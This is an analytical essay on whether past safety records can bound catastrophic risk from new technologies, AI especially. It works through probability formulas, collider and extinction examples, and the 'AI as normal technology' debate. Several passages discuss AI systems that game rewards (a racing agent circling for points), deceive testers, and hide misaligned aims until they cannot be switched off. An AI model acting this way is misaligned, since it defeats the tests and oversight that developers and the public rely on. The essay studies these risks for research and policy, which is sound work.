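A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. A more precise calculation within the same argument cannot bring it below one in a million, because that much of the risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

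Ord and colleagues use the rate at which journals retract papers to estimate roughly how often arguments fail. One study of biomedical research estimated that journals would retract between 1 and 10 papers in 1,000 if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher, and it may differ between fields.

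Some people feared that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. An influential analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, put the risk from one way this could happen below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the estimated risk.

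Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety case, which relied partly on the fact that natural collisions at similar energies had not destroyed the Earth. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see much the same record whether such collisions were safe or not. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year, so the collider still appeared safe. Their point applies to any record free of human extinction. If it is right, such a record is even weaker evidence of safety than the table above implies, but philosophers disagree about this kind of reasoning.

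Some physicists have quoted far smaller numbers. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety study for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure may be fair if the physics is right, but treating it as the overall probability would require almost unlimited confidence in the physics.

A second, independent argument can lower the floor. Mangano's study argued that any black holes the collider made would evaporate. It also argued that if they did not evaporate, similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues considered the combination much stronger than either argument alone, but still wanted more work on the chance that it was flawed.

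### Tails that stay fat

The two-regime formula assigns the new danger a definite rate. In *A Unified Bayesian Theory of Equity "Puzzles"* (2005), the economist Martin Weitzman studied a harder case, in which nobody knows how extreme a bad year can be. He assumed that yearly economic growth follows a normal distribution whose variance investors have to estimate from past growth. Averaging over the variances that fit the data produces a fat-tailed Student's t distribution.

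With ten years of data, Weitzman's formula gives a chance of about 1 in 2,600 that next year's growth will be five estimated standard deviations below average. An investor who treated the estimated variance as exact would put the chance at 1 in 3.5 million. With a hundred years of data, the formula gives about 1 in 700,000.

More data make the tails thinner, but never as thin as those of a normal distribution. In Weitzman's model, people dread extreme poverty so much that these tails make the expected harm infinite, however long the record is. He avoids this by ruling out variances above some limit, but no fixed amount of data makes the choice of limit unimportant.

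If the variance shifts over time, the tails of the forecast stop thinning as the record grows. Investors then have reason to give recent years more weight, and Weitzman showed in 2007 that this leads them to forecast with fat-tailed distributions, as Benhabib and Dave note in *Learning, Large Deviations and Rare Events* (2011). Suppose each year gets 10% less weight than the one after it. The weights then add up to no more than ten, so even a record of several centuries counts as only about ten years of data. The chance of the very bad year therefore stays near 1 in 2,600.

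How much the choice of prior matters depends on what the estimate is for. Bakshi and Skoulakis (2010), in *Do subjective expectations explain asset pricing puzzles?*, compared implausible prior beliefs with more realistic ones. Both gave almost the same probabilities of economic disaster, but they had opposite implications for the prices of shares and other assets. The choice of prior may therefore matter less to someone who only wants the probability of a disaster than to someone who has to price that risk.

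### Invented probabilities

The weak point of the two-regime formula is that q and p₁ are judgements. Someone who dislikes a new railway signal can assert a 5% chance that it has made collisions a hundred times as likely, and multiply the estimated risk by six without examining the signal.

The record since the change puts some limit on how much the possible change can add to the yearly risk. After n clean years, it adds roughly q·p₁·(1−p₁)ⁿ. This is small if p₁ is tiny, and also if p₁ is so large that an accident would probably have happened by now. It is largest when p₁ is about 1/n. With q at 5% and ten clean years, the possible change adds at most about 18 in 10,000, whatever p₁ is. People most want an answer soon after a change, but the limit doesn't help with a change made only last month.

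The possibility that the change made the plant safer hardly lowers the estimate, because p₀ is already so low. A 5% chance that the change removed the danger altogether lowers the estimate by only 0.05 in 10,000, whereas a 5% chance of the more dangerous regime raises it by 5 in 10,000. Ord and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any error in it will mean that the true risk is higher.

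This need not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reasonably argue that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster and the two risks cancel. By the same reasoning, anyone who proposes a value for q should be able to describe how the change would cause harm and why leaving things alone would not.

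When there have been many similar changes, an analyst can estimate q from how they turned out. Most new safety devices in aviation have reduced accidents, so giving each one a 5% chance of multiplying the risk by a hundred would have been badly wrong. New control software that can override the pilots belongs in a different reference class, and may warrant a higher q.

Often there are few similar changes to count. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those of the engineers who tried to stop the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers also had no large statistical trials to draw on, and the paper argues that people who cannot avoid a choice have to work with imprecise and disputed expert judgements.

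The paper also considers the "Pascal's mugging" objection, that an improbable disaster can justify anything if it is imagined to be large enough. It argues that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But this doesn't protect against invented numbers, because a probability of 10% is as easy to invent as one in a billion.

Assessors can be more careful by stating only what the evidence supports and taking the worst case consistent with it, as they can when a software system is replaced. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes such methods, and Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives worst cases for the chance that software will keep running without failure. If an assessor will say only that q is between 1% and 10%, and p₁ between 1 in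 1,000 and 1 in 100, the two-regime formula gives a risk of between 1.1 and 10.9 in 10,000. This range is wide and the bounds on q and p₁ are still judgements, but a critic can see which of them to dispute.

### Do uneventful years count as evidence about AI?

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that no such range will settle the matter for AI. It calls a probability "canonical" if the evidence leads all reasonable scientific frameworks to roughly the same value. Nobody has witnessed a huge asteroid strike, but its probability is canonical because astronomers keep measuring orbits and agree on the physics. With AI, people disagree about the mechanism. Each uneventful year is about as likely under a model that ends in catastrophe as under one that ends safely, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1 and everyone keeps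 the beliefs they started with. According to the essay, even a thousand safe years would not change this.

That claim is too strong in general. If the doomed model implies a constant risk of 1 in 100 each year, a thousand clean years reduce its odds by a factor of about 20,000. The claim does hold for models in which the danger is absent until AI systems pass some threshold of ability, because below the threshold an uneventful year is equally probable under both models. Many accounts of AI catastrophe have this form. Even so, models that fit the same past can predict different results for the next experiment, and whether a threshold exists is partly a question about how AI systems work, which researchers can study before any system reaches it.

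The essay's next argument is that new evidence can push people further apart. Suppose an AI system finds many unknown security flaws in widely used software. One person concludes that its abilities are outrunning human control and raises their estimate of the risk. Another expects the scare to bring in regulation before more dangerous systems arrive, and lowers theirs.

Some writers define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but no finite period of observation can show that a loss is permanent. Two people may therefore be estimating the probability of different events. This is a good reason to forecast something narrower, such as the deaths of a billion people within a year, even though that leaves out some outcomes people fear.

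As a remedy, the essay proposes that the rival camps choose precursors together and agree beforehand what each would mean. Its example is an AI system that acquires $100 million of computing resources illegally and without human direction. Agreeing on whether an event should raise or lower the estimate matters as much as agreeing on the event. Two analysts might both start with q at 5% and then see twelve near misses in four years. One believes that a harmful change triples the rate of near misses from one a year to three, and ends at 90%. The other believes that the safe process produces three reported near misses a year, because careful organisations report more, and that the dangerous one produces only one. This analyst ends at 0.03%.

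Precursors are therefore an answer to the essay's argument when a model predicts smaller failures before the large one. Ord and colleagues similarly recommend checking whether a risk model also predicts the right number of smaller, more common disasters. Precursors are less useful for testing a model in which AI systems behave well until people can no longer stop them, because that model predicts few earlier incidents. Someone who holds that model would have to name another observable sign, such as how a system behaves in tests that give it a chance to deceive its overseers, and say in advance which results would lower their estimate.

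## The argument that AI makes past safety records misleading

People who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe often point out that no earlier technology or AI system has caused one. Others reply that this record comes from a different underlying process. Their argument has three premises:

1. A safety record limits only the risks from the process that produced it.
2. The record of past inventions is therefore weak evidence about a new kind of invention.
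3. AI is a new kind of invention, in ways that affect the chance of a catastrophe.

If the premises hold, the records of past technologies and past AI systems are a poor guide to the danger from more capable AI systems. Few people reject the general principle that a past record can mislead when the process behind it changes. Most of the dispute is about whether AI is different enough for the principle to apply.

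### How long humanity has survived

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used humanity's survival record to estimate how high the yearly extinction risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, could be. They took *Homo sapiens* to have lasted at least 200,000 years and assumed a constant extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been 10%, which gives a tighter but less certain limit. Both limits include unknown natural dangers, because they depend only on how long people have survived.

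As with the particle collider's safety case, people could only have found a record of survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this distorts their limits by modelling the time a species needs to develop science. If extinction were very likely each year, most of the few species that developed science would have done so quickly, and would have a short past. A long past is therefore still evidence of low risk. In their simplest model, the distortion raises the strict limit by a factor of 1.2 at most. The distortion would be severe if science always took about 200,000 years to develop, but they find that implausible.

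The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined, which excludes nuclear weapons and any other technology our ancestors did not have. The table shows the yearly risk at which humanity would have had a 10% chance of surviving each period. The last two rows apply the same formula to shorter records.

| Record | Length | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 |
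| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 |
| Life with nuclear weapons | 81 years | 1 in 36 |
| Life with widely used AI chatbots | 4 years | 1 in 2.3 |

Four years of experience with chatbots can't rule out even a very high risk, though this isn't evidence that the risk is high. There is slightly more evidence for nuclear weapons. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If we assume that one nuclear war in a thousand would lead to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times the strict limit for all natural causes combined.

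Part of the past record may still apply to new dangers. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone, in all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after the largest volcanic eruption of the past two million years, which is some evidence that people would survive cold or famine from a new cause. It is much weaker evidence that they would survive a danger that could respond to their attempts to escape it.

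The natural record also limits plausible claims about old dangers that modern life has made worse. Anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 must explain how modern conditions have multiplied that chance by at least 14, and perhaps by 870.

### Bostrom's urn

Past inventions are a more relevant record, since AI is an invention. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent things.

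Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. It later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that someone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Any student could then have destroyed a city, and governments could hardly have confiscated all the world's glass. How hard a bomb is to build depends on physics, and nobody in 1933 could have worked it out from the record of earlier inventions such as steam engines and telephones.

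Bostrom explains the absence of a black ball so far by saying "We have just been lucky", but the record can't show that luck was involved. If 1 in 10 major inventions were black, the chance of drawing 100 without a black one would be about 0.003%, so the record nearly rules out a share that high. If 1 in 100 were black, the chance would be 37%, and if none were, it would be 100%. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

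The record of 100 safe inventions is more reassuring about the next invention than about a long future. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one is unsafe at about 1%, but the chance that the next 100 are all safe at only about 50%. Most people would find the rule's starting assumption too pessimistic here, but even someone who trusts the record has to accept that a small risk per invention adds up.

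The comparison with an urn leaves out that people choose which inventions to pursue and can regulate the dangerous ones. Bostrom gives treaties part of the credit for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons, so luck is not the whole explanation even in his own example. But he also notes that European ships and weapons were in effect a black ball for many indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. The clean record covers only what civilisations' own inventions have done to them, so it would be less relevant if advanced AI came to resemble an outside power more than a tool.

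### Four differences

Every invention is new in some respect, so the argument depends on differences that would make the old record misleading. One possible difference is that AI systems can pursue goals and adapt to the people who measure them. A bridge carries the same load whether or not an inspector is watching, but a system that developers reward for good scores may find ways to score well without doing what they wanted.

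In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an influential case for treating AI like earlier technologies, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss an AI agent in a boat-racing game. The agent learned to circle endlessly, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race. Anyone who saw only its score would have thought it an excellent racer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would switch it off long before anyone trusted it with more responsibility. This is a good argument about systems that misbehave whenever they get the chance, but not about a system that can tell when people are testing it.

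Copies of a model also make the same errors. Suppose 1,000 doctors each have an independent 1% chance of misjudging an unusual case. About ten will get it wrong, and the chance that more than 50 will is negligible. If 1,000 hospitals instead use copies of one model, and that model has a 1% chance of misjudging such cases, the expected number of errors is still ten, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000. The model's record will probably look perfect until the unusual case arrives, because a million routine cases are not a million independent tests of how it handles that one.

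Shared flaws caused failures before AI. Ariane 5's two inertial units failed together, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. They conclude that society should avoid depending on a few AI models. Using many copies of one model also has an advantage, since developers who find a flaw can correct it in every copy at once, whereas a thousand doctors would each have to learn the lesson.

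Developers replace their models quickly, which shortens each model's safety record. If a model is used for only six months without a serious failure, the rule of three cannot rule out a rate of up to six such failures a year. As with any replaced system, evidence about its safety therefore has to come mostly from its predecessors, and that evidence is only as good as the reasons for thinking the new model is no worse. Sceptics can reasonably answer that successive models share much, including many of their developers and training methods. This makes the old evidence relevant to ordinary faults, but less relevant to faults that depend on capabilities only the new model has.

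The difference that matters most for catastrophe is that new systems have abilities beyond those of the systems people observed behaving safely. No number of Ariane 4 flights could have shown what the software would do at Ariane 5's speed. Similarly, a model that cannot find security flaws in a bank's computers will never exploit them, so its safety record is not evidence of whether it would exploit them if it could.

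Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities will probably keep growing. They argue that ability doesn't automatically bring power, meaning the capacity to change the world, because people decide what a system may do. Computers already handle the very fast parts of running a nuclear reactor while human operators control the whole. Companies can similarly restrict an AI system to the files and tools it needs, make its actions reversible, and stop it automatically when it crosses a safety limit. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that such controls are enough without alignment, which means making a system's aims match what its developers or users intend.

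How well these controls work depends on the particular system and cannot be judged from the past record of technology. Restricting access is more promising for a program that checks invoices than for one that writes and runs software across a company's network, because the second needs wide access to be useful. Commercial pressure favours giving systems more access. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies will always be tempted to let AI complete larger tasks unaided, but they expect the resulting errors to hold companies back.

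### Good behaviour while weak

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that an AI's good safety record can become misleading as its abilities grow. He imagined years in which AI systems drive vehicles and run machinery, with occasional accidents. Smarter systems have fewer accidents, so people conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. But suppose that one system has aims its makers would reject and is clever enough to understand its situation. It would behave well while they could still switch it off, so its record until then would be the same as that of a trustworthy system. It would pursue its own aims only once they couldn't switch it off, a change Bostrom called a "treacherous turn".

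Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new system has hidden aims. If it does, there is a 20% chance that it can recognise every test and pass them all, and an 80% chance that it fails one test in 20. After the system passes 100 tests, the probability of hidden aims drops from 10% to 2.2%. Another million passes would still leave it at about 2.2%, because nearly all of that remaining probability comes from the possibility that the system has hidden aims and recognises every test.

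Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, though an important one, and note that developers already test for it. They add that AI can help detect deception and that developers can examine the inside of a system as well as its behaviour. In the example, if such an examination would expose half of the systems with hidden aims that pass every test, a clean result would cut the probability of hidden aims to 1.1%, which another million behavioural tests could not do.

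Researchers have observed some deception in leading models. This supports Bostrom's premise that a system can behave differently when it predicts that this will serve its aims. It also counts against the idea that the first sign of deception would come too late, since systems that deceive badly should appear before any that deceive well. But people can count only the deceptions they catch. If developers retrain a model each time they catch it deceiving, they may stop catching it because it has become honest or because it has become better at hiding. They cannot tell which from the number of catches alone.

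### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue more generally that earlier technologies took decades to spread, and that in that time people found the dangers and built institutions to deal with them. They expect the same with AI, however quickly the underlying methods improve. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so by calling AI "normal" they do not mean that it will be unimportant.

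When factories first got electric power, their productivity hardly rose. Owners had to redesign buildings, production lines and jobs around electricity, and the benefits took nearly 40 years to show up in the statistics. With AI, safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice, and failures like this make hospitals cautious. The tool based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which time a prediction was of little use.

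Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that careless companies tend to lose. Among firms developing driverless cars, Waymo has been cautious and has the best safety record. Uber sold its notoriously lax unit, and Cruise fell behind after it lost a licence. Regulation and competition worked together because a crash is visible and people know whom to blame. They concede that social media went differently because its harms are harder to trace and regulators were slow to act.

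Their figures on use are from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown, but later evidence still supports slow economic change. Lee Vinsel observes in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) that people are adopting generative AI in a perfectly normal, even boring, way. The journalist Derek Thompson asks whether AI is normal at all in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He agrees about jobs and growth, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). But he thinks the risks are abnormal, because new models can have dangerous abilities that even their developers did not expect.

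In that reply, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A hospital may need years to change how it works, but a criminal can use a new model against it on the day the model is released. Slow adoption therefore gives little protection against misuse, so they rely instead on defenders having the same tools, and on measures such as paying people to report software flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They point out that automated tools have for years been far better than unaided humans at finding software flaws, and that defenders eventually benefited from them. They also say that attackers had the advantage for a time in the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

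Slow adoption also offers little protection against a system that causes harm inside the company developing it, before release. Narayanan and Kapoor think most risk comes from use rather than development, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. Both choices are reasonable in an essay about the economy and everyday accidents, but an estimate of catastrophic risk that made them would omit some of the cases that worry people most.

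*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, argues that gradual effects don't show that AI belongs with past technologies. A river can rise slowly for weeks before it overflows a levee, and its slow rise is no evidence that the levee is high enough. This objection is sound, but the slow rise does give people time to build a higher levee, and that is the more modest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim.

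Whether people use the time well may depend on the safety record. Institutions have kept AI out of critical tasks partly because they distrust it. If years of good results persuade them to check it less, the Lucas critique applies, because a record built under closer checking may not predict the risk once that checking is relaxed.

Later versions of the view leave more room for a break with the past. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, holds that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, which would be a regime change. One possible source is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expected human and organisational change to set the pace, but wanted more evidence about self-improvement and thought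 institutions needed serious reform. The two sides now disagree mainly about how likely such a regime change is and how much existing institutions would slow its effects, and less about whether it is possible.

### The record of warnings

Another objection is that people who distrust technology's safety record should also consider the record of warnings about technology, which is poor. In 2023, The Free Press reprinted an essay by the economist Tyler Cowen as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. In its introduction, The Free Press mentioned Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google and was warning about AI, and asked whether people would one day remember him alongside those who thought the typewriter would ruin romance. Claims that the old rules no longer apply have also done badly in finance, where many people believed "this time is different" before the crash of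 2008.

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, writes that a wave of alarm about AI has come roughly once a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments. The latest wave followed a security incident in September 2026 and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha finds the language of these warnings familiar and thinks it distracts lawmakers.

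Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses a story about a drug. A cautious friend warns that 100 mg might be unsafe, and nothing happens. The friend gives the same warning at 250 mg and at 500 mg, and again nothing happens. The others stop listening, take 1,000 mg and die. Alexander argues that someone who says a danger may come now, and will come eventually, has not made a failed prediction each time it doesn't come.

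Warnings should still carry some weight after a run of false alarms, because the run can be good evidence against a danger and yet a poor reason to relax about the next step. A reader in the Astral Codex Ten comments gives the example of someone who is 99% sure that an event will happen on one of the next 1,000 days, each equally likely. After 990 days without the event, the chance that it will never happen has risen from 1% to about 50%. But the chance that it will happen the next day has also risen, from about 0.1% to about 5%, because only ten possible days remain.

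This calculation works only because the person named a period of 1,000 days. Another commenter compares warnings about very advanced AI to the biblical line that no one knows the day or the hour, and complains that nobody can disprove them. That criticism is fair when a forecaster won't name a range of dates or abilities within which the danger should appear. The Anthropic researcher's warning is easier to test because it has an end date, but if the event doesn't happen, that still doesn't disprove the claim that it "could" have.

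Counting failed warnings of extinction is also misleading, because nobody would be left to count a correct one. Warnings of smaller disasters would be a fairer comparison. Many of those failed too, but Karen Clark was right about Florida's hurricanes, and some mortgage analysts at UBS were right about subprime securities. They described how the loss would happen and what it would depend on, so their warnings are a better reference class for a detailed argument about AI than worries about typewriters are.

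### Could the argument excuse ignoring any record?

The argument fails if its only claim is that AI is new. Every new aircraft, drug and phone differs from the last, and if novelty were enough to set a record aside, nobody could learn from experience.

The argument holds if it is about specific differences that lead to harm. Ariane 5's higher horizontal speed was one such difference. A model's ability to recognise tests is likewise a reason to distrust its test results, but its running on newer chips is not, unless someone can explain how the chips make it more dangerous. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) make a related demand from the sceptical side. They want less attention to the worst possible consequences and more to how people embed AI in society, since any future will develop from those arrangements.

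Many past records remain useful even if the argument about specific differences is right. How often a chatbot invents legal citations this year is a reasonable guide to how often it will next month, because the task and the users are the same. That record is a poor guide to whether a much more capable system would resist being switched off. A person can therefore accept that past records are misleading about catastrophic risks and still use them to estimate everyday errors.

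The argument must also apply to alarming records. Someone who sets aside the good safety record of past inventions because AI is too different can't then cite the harms of social media as direct evidence of what AI will do. Those harms may still suggest how AI could become dangerous, but their frequency is no better an estimate of AI's risk than the frequency of harmless inventions.

### Neither safe nor dangerous

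If the argument succeeds, it removes the support for a reassuring estimate but does not by itself justify an alarming one. A dispute between Cowen and Alexander in March 2023 shows how easily people draw stronger conclusions than this.

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen argued that nobody foresaw the results of the printing press or fossil fuels when their use began, and that nobody can foresee those of AI. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He thought that long discussion tends to make people pessimistic because destruction is easier to describe than a future in which everything fits together. He concluded that America should "take the plunge" with AI.

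Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy in the title is concluding that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He imagines astronomers seeing a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. It might bring traders, scientists or missionaries, or it might be empty. One could list a hundred possibilities, only one of which is that the aliens kill everyone, but that would not make the chance of it 1%. Splitting the harmless possibilities more finely could make the chance look as small as one liked.

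Alexander also considers an appeal to base rates. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since farming began, and none wiped out humanity, so the base rate is about zero. But one could answer that early human species gave rise to more intelligent ones about a dozen times, and the new species always wiped out its predecessor, so the base rate is about 100%. Alexander calls this "reference class tennis" and does not think anyone can win it by naming another class.

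His second base rate is a debating point that the fossil record does not support. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say only that our lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The example still shows that a choice between reference classes needs a reason. The inventions resemble AI in that people made them to be useful, and the early humans resemble it, if at all, in that one side became more capable than the other. Neither base rate can settle the argument, because the dispute is over which resemblance matters for catastrophe.

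Alexander is himself wrong that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a probability of 50%. A person who knew nothing about AI would then give 50% each to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little". No two of these outcomes can happen together, so their probabilities can't total 150%. The probability given to each outcome depends on how one divides up the possibilities, which was his own objection to counting scenarios. His estimate that AI has a 33% chance of causing extinction must rest on other arguments, which the post does not give.

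Part of Cowen's case is also unaffected by the criticism. He argued that things couldn't stay as they are, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway. If so, going ahead with AI should be compared with the realistic alternatives, and he thought AI could bring immense benefits and help with other existential risks. These can be good reasons to accept a risk, but they don't make the risk small. Someone who thought the chance of extinction was 33% would need far greater benefits to justify going ahead than someone who put it at one in a million.

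A commenter on the LessWrong post *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk* observes that real uncertainty about safety should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. Suppose an optimist used the record of past technologies to estimate the risk at 1 in 10,000, and now accepts an even chance that AI falls outside that record. By the two-regime formula, the estimate becomes about 0.06% if the risk outside the record is 0.1%, and about 15% if it is 30%. The argument about records shows that the risk outside the record matters, but it is not a basis for estimating that risk.

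Narayanan and Kapoor agree that there is no useful reference class for AI risk, even though they expect AI to spread like earlier technologies. Many technologies have spread but none has caused extinction, so past cases can help predict how AI will spread but not how likely it is to cause extinction. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show it to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements all but ruled out an impact. But the astronomers were right to take the 2% seriously while they were still measuring, and research could also show that the risk from misalignment is large.

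Better security for hospitals and power grids, early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers are worth having whichever side is right, because they would help against both ordinary misuse and an AI system that escaped control. Whether to release powerful models openly depends more on which side is right. Open release would spread the means of defence and prevent a few companies from controlling the models, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour it if AI is a normal technology. They accept that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

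## What measurements of AI progress and harm show

Data can settle part of the dispute over whether AI has entered a new regime. A regime change could appear in AI systems' abilities, in the harm they cause, or in the chance of a catastrophe, and these need not change together. A locksmith who learns to open a new kind of lock won't cause more burglaries unless she or someone she teaches turns to crime, and she may prevent some by warning the manufacturer. Researchers have plenty of data on the abilities of AI systems and much less on harm, and no data series directly measures the chance of a catastrophe.

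### Testing for a break

An analyst can look for a structural break by fitting a straight line and a line that bends at some date to the same series, then comparing the two. The bent line always fits past data at least as well, even if nothing has changed, because it has more adjustable parts. A fairer test is how well each line predicts later data that the analyst left out of the fit.

Suppose an index of AI ability starts at 100, rises by 6 points a year for three years, and then rises by 14 points in the fourth, to 132. The best straight line through these five scores predicts 136.4 for the following year. A line that bends after the third year predicts 146. If the next score is 146, the bent line is exactly right and the straight line misses by 9.6 points. If the jump was a one-off and the next score is 138, the straight line misses by 1.6 points and the bent line by 8.

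In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), the research group Epoch AI ran a test of this kind on four measures of ability. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a certain date and checked the curves' predictions for the next six months, then added one more AI model to the data and repeated the process. They also checked whether leaving out a single AI model would change which curve did best.

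Progress had sped up on three of the measures. The first was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests. The second was the "time horizon" from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, which measures how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The third was an index of mathematical ability. For all three, two separate lines described the trend best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep.

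The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a single straight line did best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training them for such conditions. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year of models released before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. These subjects are therefore well suited to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct results. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

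The cause of the break in the trend is also less certain than the break itself. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the ECI's break to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, and estimated that progress became 90% faster. For METR's time horizon, it found a 40% increase in speed in October 2024.

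A break also depends on the scale. If the length of task that a model can complete doubles every seven months, the gain in hours gets bigger every time, although nothing about the process has changed. Analysts therefore use the logarithm of the time horizon, which rises in a straight line when the doubling time is constant. Benchmark indices have no such natural scale. To compare models that have taken different tests, Epoch AI's mathematics index gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and sets the chance of a correct answer at

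1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ−b))),

where a measures how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. This is the same curve that mortgage lenders used to predict defaults. Its points are convenient units, but a gain from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as a gain from 140 to 150.

The trend in METR's time horizon is much more reliable than its level. METR estimates how long each task takes people from a small number of attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, found that errors in those estimates could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every task's estimated time by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong if the error grew with difficulty, for instance because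 METR had hired more skilled people for the harder tasks.

### Pretraining loss

In November 2026, evidence of a much sharper break came from a different kind of measure. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, a stage they call pretraining. They then test it on text it hasn't seen. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th token that actually came next, its loss over N tokens is

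L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ.

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

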